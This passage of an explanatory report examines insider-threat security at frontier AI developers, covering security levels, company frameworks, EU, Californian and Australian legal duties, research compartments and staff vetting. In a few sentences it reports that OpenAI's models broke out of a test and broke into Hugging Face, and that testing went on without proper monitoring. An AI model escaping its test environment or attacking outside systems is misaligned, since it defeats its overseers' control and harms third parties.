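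Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is instead built around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports. It also includes procedures for external review, and its notes on the ASLs are in an appendix. The 2025 exclusion is therefore not a reliable guide to which insiders Anthropic now tries to stop.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* classifies models by capability. It requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capabilities, and also during development if the capabilities are "Critical". A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that High capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement trigger security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical ones. These thresholds do not correspond to RAND's classes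 of attacker, so outsiders cannot infer from a High rating which insiders a model's protection is meant to withstand. In August 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test, Abdullahi wrote in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that the bigger question was whether the framework's next version would make the company's emergency safeguards permanent.

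The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends protection roughly in line with RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. RAND does not count insiders among the threats at SL2, so a company could meet that level for a model with dangerous biological knowledge without having an insider-threat programme. SL2's logs and server rules would still make theft by staff somewhat harder.

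### Outside estimates of the level reached

Outsiders can only estimate how secure these companies are, and neither of the two estimates below comes from an audit. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. It put its fictional leading American developer at SL2 in early 2026, with work towards SL3 under way. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures in the lower levels of a related scale for research methods.

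Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, was more critical of OpenAI. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) quotes him as saying that its security was what one would expect of a lab that had grown very fast and "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". He did not rate it on RAND's scale, and his company has a commercial interest in AI security.

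The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that three people told Reuters OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the isolated environments in which it tests models. They also said that staff often modified these tools without security checks. RAND includes a yearly internal search for weaknesses even at SL1. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

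Anthropic has also had a break-in. In late October 2026, a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into the company's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user records. If Cathedral's account is right, an employee with access to those channels could have read the same discussions without hacking.

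None of this shows how well either company protects its weights, which may be far more secure than its chat channels or testing tools. SL2 with parts of SL3 seems a reasonable guess for the leading developers' security.

### What companies changed in 2026

In March 2024, a lawyer who advised smaller AI companies told Axios that some of them had not thought about insider threats at all (*Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, 2024). By the autumn of 2026, the largest developers were treating the problem as a threat from foreign states.

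In August, before OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room, a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. This was OpenAI's largest reported change. The timing suggests that the July attack, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, prompted the move. After Reuters asked about employees' complaints, OpenAI announced that it was planning another "internal security sprint".

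Companies have also recruited former intelligence staff. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff. Anthropic told the newspaper that it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. In a filing before its stock-market listing in November, the company said that people using false identities had applied for jobs, and warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after they joined.

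OpenAI had already hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security in August 2025. For SL4, RAND recommends that a security team have at least ten people with practical experience of capable state attackers. These appointments are a step towards that, but they do not by themselves limit anyone's access.

Some AI companies limit which parts of their buildings employees can enter. OpenAI now uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit. Such barriers would have made it harder for an engineer to walk into an executive conference room, as prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan did. They would not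 stop someone who borrowed a colleague's badge, or an authorised visitor who left a device behind.

Limits on access also do little to stop staff from talking too freely. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that employees who let information slip in casual conversations or conference talks were a major risk that technical controls alone could not address. Regular training is likely to help more with these employees than with deliberate thieves, who already know they are breaking the rules.

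### Legal duties in Europe, California and Australia

The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to protect the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. By default, the requirement covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies with the law another way.

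Under the code, a company must state which attackers its security is meant to withstand, and these must include insiders. It should check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights, train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and look for signs of tampering in training data. A company can use other measures if they achieve the same aims.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The law doesn't set a minimum standard, so a company could comply with a weak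 plan if it described the plan honestly and carried it out.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with both regimes. The framework has a section on security and another on who inside the company is responsible for managing risk.

Under rules Australia made in 2023, many operators of critical infrastructure must have a programme for managing risks from their own personnel. They must identify their "critical workers", people whose absence or misconduct could seriously damage the service and who have access to its critical components. Operators decide for themselves who counts as a critical worker, but may give these workers access only after assessing them as suitable. They must also reduce the risks from malicious or careless staff, and from people who are leaving, as far as is reasonably practicable. They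 can ask the government to run a background check.

| | Who has the duty | What it must do about insiders | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Developers of the most capable models that have signed it | Plan for insider threats, check people with access to unreleased weights, train staff | The European Commission's AI Office |
| SB 53 | Large developers covered by California law | Publish and follow a plan to protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | California's attorney general |
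| Australian rules | Operators of listed critical infrastructure | Identify critical workers, assess them before giving access, manage departures | The operator's board, then the government through an annual report |

All three systems rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and Australia's government can order an operator to fix a seriously deficient programme. Officials may not be able to tell from a well-written plan whether a company follows it, so inspections and reports from employees matter. SB 53 protects some staff from retaliation if they report serious dangers.

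The duties to report incidents differ more. Under the EU code, a signatory has five days to send the AI Office a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including exfiltration of the model's weights. In California, the theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. A spy who copied a model for a foreign government would probably not trigger that part of the Californian definition.

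The European and Californian rules also focus on weights. Ding took designs for data centres, and Alfozan is accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room. A company could protect its weights as the rules require and still lose its designs or have its meetings bugged. Australia's rules are broader in one respect, because they cover anyone with access to a critical component. But they apply to a data centre when it stores important data for governments or other critical services, not simply because someone trains AI there.

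### Speed and open research against compartments

A company can protect its methods by dividing research into compartments, so that each team sees only what it needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this the central principle for protecting research knowledge. Compartments reduce the number of places where a method can leak and the number of people who know all of it.

Many researchers dislike compartmentalisation, for good reasons. AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss their work freely, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept some of that openness to attract staff and encourage new ideas. An engineer may see that a colleague's method solves his problem, but only if he can read about the method. Compartments can also hide mistakes, because fewer people can check each result. If they slow a company down, it may lose its lead to a competitor that takes fewer precautions,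 and the security would then have achieved little.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, described the commercial pressure on AI leaders, who he wrote "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Frenkel and colleagues report that, before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and were told that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible.

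Supporters of compartments can reply that a company gains little by giving up security for speed if its results leak to a competitor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

The disagreement depends largely on how much compartments slow research and how much they reduce theft, and nobody knows either number well. Suppose that a company has a six-month lead and that compartments slow its work by 10%, so it loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a serious theft would wipe out the lead, the compartments are worth having only if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 20 percentage points. If they slow work by only 2%, a cut of 4 points is enough.

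Companies have reason to start with the least burdensome measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the first two levels of their scale for protecting research methods impose little burden, and that the third, which adds an insider-threat programme, is probably achievable within an ordinary company. Levels four and five could involve shielded rooms, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A company can also choose different levels for different assets, such as level four for weights and level two for methods, if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

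But the calculation includes only the company's own losses. If a stolen model helped someone build a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on other people. A developer may therefore spend too little on security even if it judges its own interests correctly. This is the strongest reason for legal duties and public money. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in measures that companies cannot justify commercially. The argument holds even though several of the researchers, as they disclose, work for security companies that could profit from their recommendations.

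### Suspicion by nationality or by conduct

Aschenbrenner has also said that OpenAI's human resources department told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI has disputed his description of its security. His account raises the difficult question of whether employers should treat staff from certain countries as a greater risk.

People who would do so can point to real differences in how governments behave. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. A government can also threaten an employee's parents if they live under its control. RAND cites reports that China intimidates and coerces people abroad on an unparalleled scale. Even a completely loyal employee may give in to such pressure, and ignoring it would leave both the employee and the company unprotected.

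Under American law, showing certain controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can already count as exporting it and may require a licence. But the law generally bars employers from rejecting applicants because of their national origin.

One argument against restricting access by nationality is that it would exclude many honest people for each malicious insider it stopped. Suppose that 2,000 of a company's 5,000 staff come from one country, and that one in 2,000 of them is a malicious insider, five times the rate of one in 10,000 among their colleagues. On average, the company would have one malicious insider from that country and 0.3 from everywhere else. Keeping all 2,000 away from sensitive work would restrict about 1,999 honest people to stop one malicious insider, and would still miss nearly a quarter of the malicious insiders.

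It would also seriously harm AI developers. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. If the researchers who had studied in China felt unwelcome, some would legally take their knowledge there.

Foreign intelligence services can also adapt by recruiting people nobody suspects. RAND's examples include Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who said he spied for money, and Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst whom Cuba recruited because she opposed US policy in Central America. Both were American, so screening by nationality would not have flagged them. A company that looked mainly for Chinese spies might also have paid little attention to a Saudi engineer.

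In 2018, the US Justice Department started its China Initiative to counter economic espionage linked to China. It ended the programme in 2022 after several cases against academics had collapsed. A senior official accepted that the programme had created a perception that the department treated people with ties to China more harshly.

Vetting based on conduct and access would apply the same rules to everyone who can reach the same material. A company could require each person with access to weights or unpublished methods to disclose outside jobs, business interests and approaches from foreign officials. An engineer of any nationality who failed to disclose a post as chief technology officer of a Beijing startup would break this rule. Employees could still lie, as Ding did when Google questioned him, but investigators would have something specific to check.

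An employer cannot identify from conduct alone someone who has done nothing wrong yet but whose family is in danger. It can ask all staff with sensitive access whether anyone could put pressure on them, and consider the answers individually. An engineer with parents in an authoritarian country might then get a confidential contact to call about any threats. The engineer might also need a second person's approval for the most sensitive tasks, as should colleagues with the same access, whatever their family circumstances. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if the usual result is help rather than the loss of their job.
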